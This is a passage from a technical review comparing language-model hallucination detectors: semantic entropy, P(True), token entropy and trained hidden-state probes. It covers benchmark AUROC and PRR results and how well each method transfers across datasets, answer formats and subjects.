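| P(True), zero-shot | 0 | One short prompt | 0 | Probabilities of two tokens |
| P(True), with samples and examples | 10 | One long prompt | Up to 20 | Probabilities of two tokens |
| P(True), zero-shot, from repeated verdicts | 0 | Ten one-word replies | 0 | Text only |
| Hidden-state probe | 0 | One weighted sum | About 128 to 400 | Hidden states |

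The 20 examples for P(True) also need ten samples each, but these are generated only once. The number of samples should match across methods, or at least be reported. Srey and colleagues gave their sampling baselines five samples per query, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues used.

Whether a closed model returns token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. The best evidence here comes from users on the providers' forums, not from official documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an OpenAI forum thread active in early 2026, a user says the GPT-5 series is expected to return an error message that reasoning models do not support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got token probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed data format. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses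 API support logprobs?* reports that GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason before answering, accepted a request for the 20 most likely tokens.

On Google's forum, a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for logprobs. According to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. These posts concern older models, so a test request is the surest way to find out what a current model returns.

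Twenty probabilities per position are enough to compute P(True) if both labels are among them, but they only approximate token entropy. If no probabilities are available, the options are discrete semantic entropy, P(True) estimated from repeated verdicts, or a probe on the hidden states of a surrogate model.

### Signs of an unfair comparison

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, listed the properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have and found no existing benchmark with all of them. Readers therefore have to check the set-up of each comparison themselves. These are common warning signs:

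- **A prompt tuned for one method only.** If researchers try ten equally good P(True) prompts on 400 test answers and report the best, its AUROC could be about 0.04 too high.
- **Heavy tuning of the new method against untuned baselines.** *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that leading detectors needed extensive tuning across datasets, yet did no better than linear probes after a correction for a spurious correlation in the data.
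- **A layer or token position chosen on test data**, which inflates only the probe's result.
- **Pooled subjects.** A detector can get a good AUROC on a mixture by recognising which subject is harder, so each subject needs its own figure.
- **Word-overlap grading of long answers**, particularly without a length baseline or a check against human grades.
- **No confidence intervals.** On 400 answers, a lead of 0.02 may be noise.

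## Results when training and test questions come from the same source

Published comparisons disagree about which method is best, even when a probe's training and test questions come from the same dataset. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) found that semantic entropy performed much better than P(True) and a trained classifier, while Srey and colleagues (2026) found that trained probes performed much better than token entropy. Both results can be right, because the studies asked for different kinds of answers and tested different sets of methods.

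### Semantic entropy ahead in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues used five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school math word problems). They took 400 training questions and 400 test questions from each. The six models were chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They prompted the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. They left out the reference passages that accompany some questions, because the models made too few errors when given them. GPT-4 graded the answers.

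| Method | Mean AUROC, 30 combinations of model and dataset | Graded answers per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0 |
| P(True), with samples and examples | 0.698 | Up to 20 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 | 0 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 | 400 |

Semantic entropy had the highest average score, and it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The discrete version did about as well.

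The other three methods' average scores differ by at most 0.011, which is too little to rank them. A single test of this size has a standard error of about 0.026. Averaging 30 independent results would reduce that to 0.005, but the models answered questions from the same five datasets, so 0.01 may be more realistic. Semantic entropy's lead of 0.09 is much too large to be noise of this kind.

The 0.687 for embedding regression probably comes from classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset, because there is one such classifier for each of the 30 combinations. The article's main text does not state this. The article plots the result of training on a different dataset as a separate, lower bar, without giving the number in the text. Semantic entropy scored higher than embedding regression in both cases.

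Embedding regression did worse than semantic entropy, although it can in principle catch errors that a model repeats, which semantic entropy cannot. The researchers take this as a sign that confabulations are a principal category of error. A badly fitted classifier would produce the same result, so their argument depends on how well the classifier was fitted.

The average AUROC of 0.790 is better evidence for the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.45 when the model repeated all its wrong answers across samples, and about 0.87 when its wrong answers varied. If those values held here, about four fifths of the wrong answers would have to vary for the average to reach 0.79. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and questions.

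### Probes ahead in 2026

Srey and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets: three with short factual answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two with yes-or-no answers (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two with multiple-choice answers (ARC and CommonsenseQA). They compared 19 inputs to a linear probe. The hidden state averaged over answer tokens and layers scored highest, at 0.83, followed by the last token's hidden state at 0.82 (see the earlier table).

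Scores computed from token probabilities did far worse. Mean token entropy averaged 0.58, the mean probability of the most likely token 0.57, and perplexity 0.53. When the team ranked the 19 inputs within each test, the averaged hidden state had a mean rank of 3.7, compared with 12.9 for token entropy.

These numbers probably overstate the gap. Each of the weak scores was the only input to its own linear probe, which had to learn whether a high value means a right or wrong answer. If a probe learns this backwards, an AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.30, and a few such reversals pull down the average. The researchers saw reversed rankings with two other single-number inputs when they changed the training data.

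Their rule of stopping after 20 passes without a better validation AUROC could also cause reversals in matched tests. With one input, the AUROC doesn't change until the weight changes sign, so training might stop before correcting a weight that started with the wrong sign.

Perplexity can do much better without a probe trained on it. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it on TriviaQA with four small models and got AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.82. Even so, only the best of those four results matches the average Srey and colleagues report for hidden-state probes over seven datasets.

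Srey and colleagues cite *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), by Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, as one of the studies suggesting that probes on internal states are among the most effective ways to detect false answers.

### Why similar classifiers scored 0.69 and 0.82

Embedding regression and one of the strongest probes in the 2026 study are both linear classifiers on the final layer's hidden state. Several obvious explanations for the difference in their scores are weak.

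The number of labels explains little of the difference in results. Srey and colleagues trained on about twice as many answers per dataset, but their probes on the last hidden state improved little with more than 256 labeled answers.

The choice of layer explains even less, because both classifiers used the last layer, and averaging over all tokens and layers added only 0.01 in the 2026 study. The graders were also similar. Both teams used a language model to judge free-form answers, although Srey and colleagues could check yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers directly against the reference.

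The form of the answers is a more likely cause. Srey and colleagues told their models to output only the final answer, so the last token usually belongs to the answer itself. In the 2024 study, the models wrote full sentences averaging 96 characters, and the last token may come well after the name or date that makes the sentence true or false. If the 2024 classifier used the hidden state before the answer, as P(IK) does, it had no information about the answer's wording.

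The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Four of the seven datasets in the 2026 study have a fixed set of possible answers, while none of the five in the 2024 study do. It may be easier to train a probe to recognize a wrong "yes" than a wrong answer about a protein's function.

Finally, each team put most of its effort into the methods it was studying. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed semantic entropy, ran tests to choose the number of samples and the entailment model, and picked GPT-3.5 partly for its detection performance. For their classifier, they deliberately used a simple version of P(IK). Srey and colleagues compared 19 inputs and three classifier types, but did not include semantic entropy or P(True) in their matched tests on the seven datasets. The difference between 0.82 and 0.79 doesn't show which method is better, because the two numbers also come from different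 models and questions. A fair test would require training a 2026-style probe on sentence-length answers and scoring the same answers with semantic entropy.

### Two benchmarks without a trained probe

Two larger studies compared many existing methods. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) covers question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and code. Neither study includes a correctness probe of the kind Srey and colleagues trained, so of the three approaches compared here, they provide evidence only on entropy and P(True).

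| Study | Token entropy | Naive entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Srey and colleagues, seven datasets | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ou and colleagues, direct answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Vashurin and colleagues tested methods that use hidden states without correctness labels. These methods fit a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of training examples and treat an answer as uncertain if its hidden states lie far from that distribution. Most of these methods did poorly on every task.

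Srey and colleagues tried a related input, the distance at each layer between an answer's hidden state and those of correct training answers. A linear probe on these distances had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the last hidden state. Distance measures how unusual a hidden state is but not the direction in which it differs, and that direction seems to contain much of the information about correctness.

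### Answer length

Vashurin and colleagues measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR):

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) ÷ (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Each area lies under a curve that plots the average quality of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are removed. A PRR of 1 means the order is perfect, 0 means it is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse than random. In the earlier example with five answers, the area was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for random order and 0.87 for perfect order, so the PRR is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works with graded quality scores, so it suits translations and summaries.

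The table shows some of their results by answer length. They come from the base versions of Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Stable LM 2 (12 billion), pooled over seven datasets. AlignScore, the consistency model described earlier, measured answer quality. "Deg" is a score based on how similar the sampled answers are to one another, according to a language-inference model.

| Score (PRR, higher is better) | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
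|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Naive entropy | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Deg | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

For the shortest answers, sequence probability does best and semantic entropy has almost no advantage over naive entropy. Many of these answers are single letters from multiple-choice questions, so each option can be written in only one way. The model's probabilities give its full distribution over the options exactly, while sampling requires extra answers and only estimates that distribution.

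Semantic entropy outperforms naive entropy by 0.15 for answers of 86 to 138 characters. Answers in the 2024 study averaged 96 characters, so the study tested semantic entropy under favorable conditions. Full sentences can express the same fact in many different ways, but one-word answers leave less room for variation, so systems that give them should expect a smaller benefit.

The length groups also contain different tasks. Long outputs include worked mathematics, translations and summaries, which can be poor without containing a false statement. Token-based scores may therefore perform worse on longer outputs partly because the tasks differ. Pooling the datasets can also make a score look better or worse just because its values are higher on one dataset than on another.

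Deg did well in both benchmarks, and neither benchmark's team invented it. Vashurin and colleagues found that a version of it performed best on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages. Ou and colleagues placed it and a close relative first in their overall ranking for direct answers. However, that ranking averages seven measures, and two of them, the area under the accuracy curve and the area under the error curve, contain the same information because they always add up to 1.

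Deg and semantic entropy both measure how much sampled answers agree in meaning, but Deg uses degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups. This may help with partly overlapping answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998".

### P(True) across model families

P(True) has the least consistent results of any method here. The table gives AUROCs from Ou and colleagues on TriviaQA, where the models answered directly. The reported margins of error are 0.01 or less.

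| Score | Qwen3 (1.7B) | Qwen3 (4B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

P(True) was close to guessing for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and tripling the size did not help. With the larger Qwen model, it was the best of the 16 methods tested on direct answers. Farquhar and colleagues also saw P(True) improve with model size and suggested that it might become competitive for very capable models. Only the Qwen results fit that pattern, so size alone cannot predict whether P(True) will work. Ou and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model family can assess its own outputs.

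Whether sampling is worthwhile also depends on the model. On the same dataset, sequence probability beat semantic entropy by 0.09 for the larger Qwen model but lost to it by 0.22 for the larger Llama model. An average over models would have hidden this reversal, which matters to anyone using just one of them.

The results for code are too noisy to add much. They come from HumanEval, a benchmark with only 164 programming problems. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.70 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.64 for the larger one, each with a margin of 0.04 to 0.05.

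The results for P(True) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, need even more caution. For the smaller Qwen model, most methods' results imply that it answers about 2% of questions correctly when it doesn't show its working. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking would have an AURAC of about 0.10. P(True) has an AURAC of 0.13, despite an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Its results therefore almost certainly come from different answers, or different correctness labels, than the other methods' results. The same mismatch appears for the larger Qwen model on GSM8K, but not in the P(True) results on TriviaQA.

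Vashurin and colleagues found P(True) no better than random in most of their question-answering tests. They suggest that their models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, were too small to identify questions they could not answer correctly. Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.698 for P(True) with models mostly of similar size, so the prompt probably matters too. Their prompt included sampled answers and graded examples, which are absent from the version Vashurin and colleagues describe.

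The strongly negative values for P(True), such as −0.51 for answers of 7 to 24 characters, are harder to explain. An uninformative score would get a value near 0. A value this low means answers with a high P(True) were worse than average, perhaps because the models gave higher scores on one of the harder datasets. Checking P(True) within each dataset would show whether this is the reason.

### Claims in longer texts

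Farquhar and colleagues tested paragraphs only with biographies written by GPT-4. On the 150 claims from these biographies, discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both P(True) with the regenerated answers in the prompt and a plain question asking whether the claim was likely to be true. They did not include a trained classifier in this comparison.

P(True) did slightly better than semantic entropy in one part of the test, which measured accuracy after the system withheld the 20% of claims it was least sure about. Only 120 claims remain, so each one changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and the difference may be due to one or two claims. The overall AUROCs are also uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05 if they are near 0.75.

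The team also set semantic entropy to its maximum for any question where more than half of the new answers contained refusal phrases such as "not available" or "unknown". This is sensible, since refusing to answer a question about a fact contradicts having stated that fact in the biography. But part of the result may come from recognising refusals rather than from measuring entropy over meanings.

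Vashurin and colleagues tested claims on a larger scale. They had models write biographies of 100 famous people in four languages, then used GPT-4 to split the texts into claims and check them. Mistral's English texts contained 2,499 claims, about a fifth of them unsupported. The table gives AUROCs for spotting unsupported claims. "Claim-conditioned probability", the method by Fadeeva and colleagues described earlier, isolates uncertainty about the claimed fact.

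| Score | Mistral, English | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic | Vikhr, Russian | Yi, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the claim's tokens | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Claim-conditioned probability led in four of the five columns and tied with P(True) in Chinese. Several of the benchmark's authors also invented this method, so an independent test would be useful. The result is plausible, though, because most tokens in a biography could be replaced without making it false. P(True) beat maximum token entropy in Russian and Chinese but not in English or Arabic. The models also differed between languages, so language may not be the cause.

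The benchmark includes no sampling methods for claims, because a second biography may not mention the same facts. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by asking separate questions about each claim.

The best matched figure for probes is an AUROC of 0.78, which Srey and colleagues got from the last hidden state with 256 labelled claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies. On the same claims, probes scored 0.77 with the lookback ratio, 0.71 with internal variance and 0.64 with the ten largest token probabilities from every layer. The mean probability of the most likely token, which needs no training, scored 0.66, so a poor choice of input can cancel the benefit of having labels. Each figure has a margin of about 0.02.

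The 0.78 is not directly comparable with the 0.74 for claim-conditioned probability, because the 0.74 comes from a different model writing about more famous people. But the method that reached 0.78 was trained on a few hundred labels and did 0.12 better than a simple probability score on the same claims.

Srey and colleagues cite two studies that support using probes on long texts. They report that *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), by Han, Band and colleagues, shows that linear probes on hidden states can detect factual errors in long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, looks for errors in individual names and other entities while the model is still writing. Probes are practical for this because the hidden states are already available at each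 token, while semantic entropy can't be computed until extra samples have been generated.

### Answers that include reasoning

Srey and colleagues found that asking the model for one sentence of reasoning weakened their probes. They suggest this is because short explanations consist largely of stock phrases, which add tokens but little information about whether the answer is right. Longer reasoning has more relevant content, but it also moves the answer to a later position and can dilute the signal.

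When an input averages over tokens, an explanation dilutes the answer's contribution. If a model writes 20 tokens of explanation and a one-token answer, the answer contributes only 1/21 of the average, compared with all of it when the model answers directly.

The researchers ran two tests of this explanation on a Gemma model's answers to StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning. In one test, they had another language model mark the sentences that added nothing to the reasoning, deleted them, ran the shortened text through Gemma again and recomputed the probe's inputs. In the other, they kept the full text but averaged only over the reasoning tokens or only over the answer tokens.

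Averaging over the answer tokens helped some hidden-state probes but severely weakened some probes based on probabilities. Deleting text usually changed the results more than averaging over fewer tokens did. Dilution is therefore only part of the explanation. The extra sentences also change the hidden states of the tokens that follow them. Anyone who changes a prompt to ask for explanations should retrain the probe on the new answers and remeasure its AUROC.

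These experiments used ordinary prompts with the models' built-in thinking mode switched off, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. Srey and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on how reasoning affects confidence. In their summary, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2026), by Yoon, Kim and colleagues, found that reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence, while *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2026), by Mei, Zhang and colleagues, did not find a consistent improvement. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning may inflate probability-based confidence on multiple-choice questions, including when the answer is wrong. These findings do not show whether entropy, P(True) or a probe best ranks a reasoning model's answers.

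### Larger and hosted models

None of the four comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026. The largest model with a trained classifier is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the 2024 study, and the largest model probed in the 2026 study has 12 billion parameters. Developers of closed models generally do not expose hidden states, so outside researchers cannot easily extend these tests to the strongest systems.

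Some evidence on hosted models comes from methods that need only text. Ou and colleagues report that, averaged over methods, detection worked better for DeepSeek-V3 than for the small Qwen and Llama models on trivia and mathematics, but worse on code. Vashurin and colleagues found that the best method for GPT-4o mini depended on the type of question. On TriviaQA and CoQA, agreement between samples clearly beat both P(True) and asking the model to state its confidence. On MMLU, where the answer is one of four letters, stated confidence was notably better than agreement between samples.

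## Results when the subject changes

A probe trained on one dataset usually has a lower AUROC on another, and sometimes it does no better than guessing. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested, for instance, scored lower when its training questions came from a different dataset. Papers often call any such test a "domain shift", but up to four things can change between the training and test questions:

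- **Subject:** what the questions are about, such as law or medicine.
- **Dataset:** which collection the questions come from. Two collections on the same subject can differ in difficulty, wording, base rate and grading rules.
- **Answer format:** whether the model gives a letter, a yes or no, a short phrase or several paragraphs.
- **Task:** what the model has to do, such as recall a fact, do a sum, classify a sentence or write code.

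Changing the subject almost always means changing the dataset, and often the format and task too. If a probe trained on trivia does badly on multiple-choice law questions, the cause may be the multiple-choice format rather than the subject.

### From trivia to arithmetic, code and mathematics

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of P(IK) on trivia alone and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, filling in the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and Python functions. They tested both versions on these four tasks and on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, which neither had seen in training.

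| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For the version trained on trivia, every row after the first differs from the training data in subject, dataset and task. The Python and GSM8K rows also differ in answer format, because their answers are long.

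The fairest way to measure the loss is to compare the two versions on the same test questions, since some tasks are easier to predict than others. By this measure, training on trivia alone lowered AUROC by 0.06 on arithmetic, 0.19 on Python and 0.25 on LAMBADA. Comparing each task with trivia instead would make P(IK) appear to improve on arithmetic.

On arithmetic, the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but they were poorly calibrated. The Brier score was 0.194, more than four times the 0.042 of the version trained on arithmetic. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, an ideal rescaling would cut the Brier score to about 0.11 or less without changing the ranking. An operator could therefore correct much of the miscalibration with a small set of graded arithmetic problems.

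Rescaling would help far less on LAMBADA, where the ranking itself was poor. The Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time, so many of the predictions must have been confidently wrong. The Python Brier score of 0.164 is almost as good as the one for trivia, but the base rate may explain much of that. If the model solved 20% of the problems, predicting 0.20 for every problem would give a Brier score of 0.16.

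### Changing the dataset and changing the answer format

To separate some of these changes, Srey and colleagues grouped their seven benchmarks by answer format into short answer, yes or no, and multiple choice. For each of their 19 inputs, they trained a linear probe on each benchmark and tested it on the other six. Of the 42 pairs of training and test benchmarks, 10 keep the same format and 32 change it.

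The table gives average AUROCs for Qwen3-8B.

| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state, averaged over answer tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten largest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |

In matched tests, the first three inputs averaged 0.82 to 0.83 over five models. Those averages include other models, so they are only a rough guide to how far Qwen3-8B's scores fell. Still, changing the dataset but keeping the format seems to have lowered the hidden-state probes' scores by about 0.03, and changing both seems to have lowered them by about 0.2.

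The subject also changes in many of the same-format pairs. A probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on SciQ moves from general trivia to science, but the model still writes a short answer and the same judge grades it. A change of subject therefore doesn't necessarily make a probe fail. The evidence that a change of answer format hurts probes is less clear, because the task changes too. BoolQ questions come with a passage to read and StrategyQA questions require several steps of reasoning, while the short-answer questions mostly test recall.

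When the format changed, the lookback ratio went from the best input to nearly useless. Internal variance was well behind in matched tests, but it barely got worse and did best across formats. Choosing an input by matched AUROC alone would have ruled it out.

The team repeated the test with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Hidden states and attention features again lost much of their advantage across formats, but the individual inputs ranked in a substantially different order. Internal variance is therefore worth trying on a new model, though it may not rank first.

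Mean token entropy averaged only 0.39 and 0.42 in these tests, but those figures are not a fair measure of how well entropy detects wrong answers, because it had again passed through a trained probe that can rank answers backwards. The same flaw can make a change of dataset look helpful. One single-number measure of how much the layers differ had a matched average AUROC of 0.53 but reached 0.72 on new datasets in the same format. The researchers attribute this increase to unstable directions and warn against reading it as a real improvement.

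### From biographies to other subjects

In a second test, Srey and colleagues compared a hidden-state probe with entropy used directly, without a probe. They had three models write about people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films, using prompts such as "Tell me the history of" followed by a city's name. The texts formed nine sets, two of them biographies. The first biography set covered 100 people, and the other eight sets covered 50 subjects each. Another language model split the texts into claims, producing 542 to 983 claims per set for each of the three models.

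The team trained a linear probe on the last hidden state using 256 claims from the first set of biographies. The table shows its AUROC for Qwen3-8B on all nine sets, alongside two scores that need no labels.

| Claims about | Probe trained on first biographies | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first set | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 33% |
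| People, second set | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 67% |
| Artworks | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 86% |
| Books | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Cities | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 72% |
| Events | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 89% |
| Inventions | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Landmarks | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Films | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 77% |
| Average of the last eight sets | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | |

The probe beat entropy by 0.11 on the biographies it was trained for. Entropy did better on seven of the other eight sets and tied with the probe on the eighth, events. Entropy's average lead of 0.06 is unlikely to be noise, because the averages have standard errors of only about 0.01, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for individual results.

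Most of the probe's drop in AUROC had already appeared on the second set of biographies, where the subject, format and task were all the same. Its AUROC was 0.65 there and averaged 0.62 on the seven other subjects. Changing the subject therefore lowered AUROC by at most about 0.03 beyond the drop from using a new dataset, which is little evidence that the probe had learned something specific to people.

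The other two models show the same pattern. Gemma's probe fell from 0.74 to 0.56 on the second set of biographies and averaged 0.60 on the seven other subjects. Llama's probe fell from 0.66 to 0.56 and also averaged 0.56 on the other subjects.

The two sets of biographies covered different people and had slightly different prompts, since only the first asked for a single paragraph. The grading differed more, because the judge had reference texts only for the first set. All eight shifted tests therefore also changed the grading rules. A probe trained on the second set of biographies might have done better on films and cities, but the study did not test this.

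The entropy results help show how much of the drop was due to training. The values in the last two columns would stay the same if the new claims were as easy to judge as the old ones.

| Model | Probe, first biographies | Probe, other eight sets | Entropy, first biographies | Entropy, other eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
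| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

With Llama, entropy's performance fell almost as much as the probe's. Entropy uses no training data, so the new claims were probably harder for any detector to judge, or their labels were less accurate. With Gemma, entropy's performance fell about half as much as the probe's. Qwen was the only model whose probe got worse while entropy held steady. In one matched test with Llama, entropy beat the hidden-state probe by 0.09, so a matched probe does not always do better than entropy.

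Qwen's probes on inputs other than hidden states started lower than its hidden-state probe but lost less when the subject changed. The internal-variance probe fell from 0.71 on the first biographies to an average of 0.64 on the other sets, and the probe on the ten largest probabilities from every layer fell from 0.64 to 0.62. Entropy still beat both on the other sets. However, Gemma's lookback-ratio probe fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and Llama's internal-variance probe from 0.77 to 0.66, and both lost more than the same model's hidden-state probe.

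The study's most demanding test changed all four things at once. The team trained probes on about 7,000 pooled answers from the seven short benchmarks and applied them to the claims in the longer texts. On the eight sets other than the first biographies, the last hidden state averaged 0.58 for Qwen, 0.59 for Gemma and 0.55 for Llama, compared with 0.68, 0.59 and 0.66 for internal variance.

Srey and colleagues describe these ready-made probes as a practical starting point when nobody has labelled any claims in the target subject. They take little compute because they need no extra samples. But mean token entropy takes equally little compute and averaged 0.68, 0.61 and 0.66. The 7,000 labels therefore gave little or no improvement over mean token entropy, which needs no labels.

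### Six subjects and "hallucination neurons"

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested classifiers across six fields, including law, finance and code, which differ more from trivia than films do from biographies. The classifiers' inputs were individual neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward network. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons were enough to predict whether a model would answer a general-knowledge question falsely.

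The score for each neuron multiplies its activation by the length of the vector of weights through which it affects the rest of the model:

neuron score = activation × length of output weight vector

A model has several hundred thousand such neurons. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the "hallucination neurons" for that subject.

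The researchers trained a classifier on each subject and tested it on all six, for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC over the models, with results in bold where the training and test subjects were the same.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
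| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

Matched tests averaged 0.783 and shifted tests 0.563. Code lowers both averages, because the classifiers could hardly detect errors in it even after training on it. Without code, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so the gap is about the same. The gap ranged from 0.16 for Llama 3.1 to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear trend with model size.

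Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Their test can't establish this, because the datasets also differ in format and task:

| Subject | What the model does | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| General | Answers trivia questions | Free text |
| Law | Identifies the holding of a court case | Five options |
| Finance | Classifies the sentiment of financial sentences | Three classes |
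| Science | Answers grade-school science questions | Four options |
| Morality | Judges whether an action is wrong | Two classes |
| Code | Judges whether code has a security vulnerability | Two classes |

A "hallucination" in the finance dataset is therefore a misread tone, which has little in common with inventing a fact.

Transfer was best between law and science, the only two subjects with ordinary multiple-choice questions. It averaged 0.71 across the two directions, compared with 0.55 for the other 28 pairs. The researchers suggest that this is because both subjects rely on structured reasoning, but the shared answer format explains the result equally well. The format explanation also fits Srey and colleagues' finding that probes transfer much better when the format stays the same. Transfer between morality and code was poor even though they share a two-way format, but this is weak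 evidence against the format explanation because the classifiers for code barely worked in the first place.

Results for individual models are less reliable than the averages. Test sets had between 26 and 264 answers. On Llama's morality test, which had only 26, the classifier trained on general questions scored 0.876, higher than the 0.805 scored by the one trained on morality. If half of those answers were wrong, the standard error would be about 0.09. The paper also reports two different matched results for Llama on finance, 0.890 in the main results and 0.662 in a robustness check. Averaged over all models and subjects, the robustness check gives 0.79, almost the same as the main result.

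On a new subject, some classifiers tended to rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones. For the Nemotron model, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on morality. With 66 test answers, that is too far below 0.5 to be sampling noise alone. A detector like this is worse than none, because an operator who relied on it would withhold right answers more often than wrong ones.

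### A detector that worked on new subjects

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample in which the subject changed but the format and task did not. Its detector tests which words in the question an answer depends on. In one example, a model has to choose which of two musicians, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The researchers suggest that the model associates the record label more strongly with Clapton and that this outweighs the clue about the All-Stars.

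The detector works in four steps:

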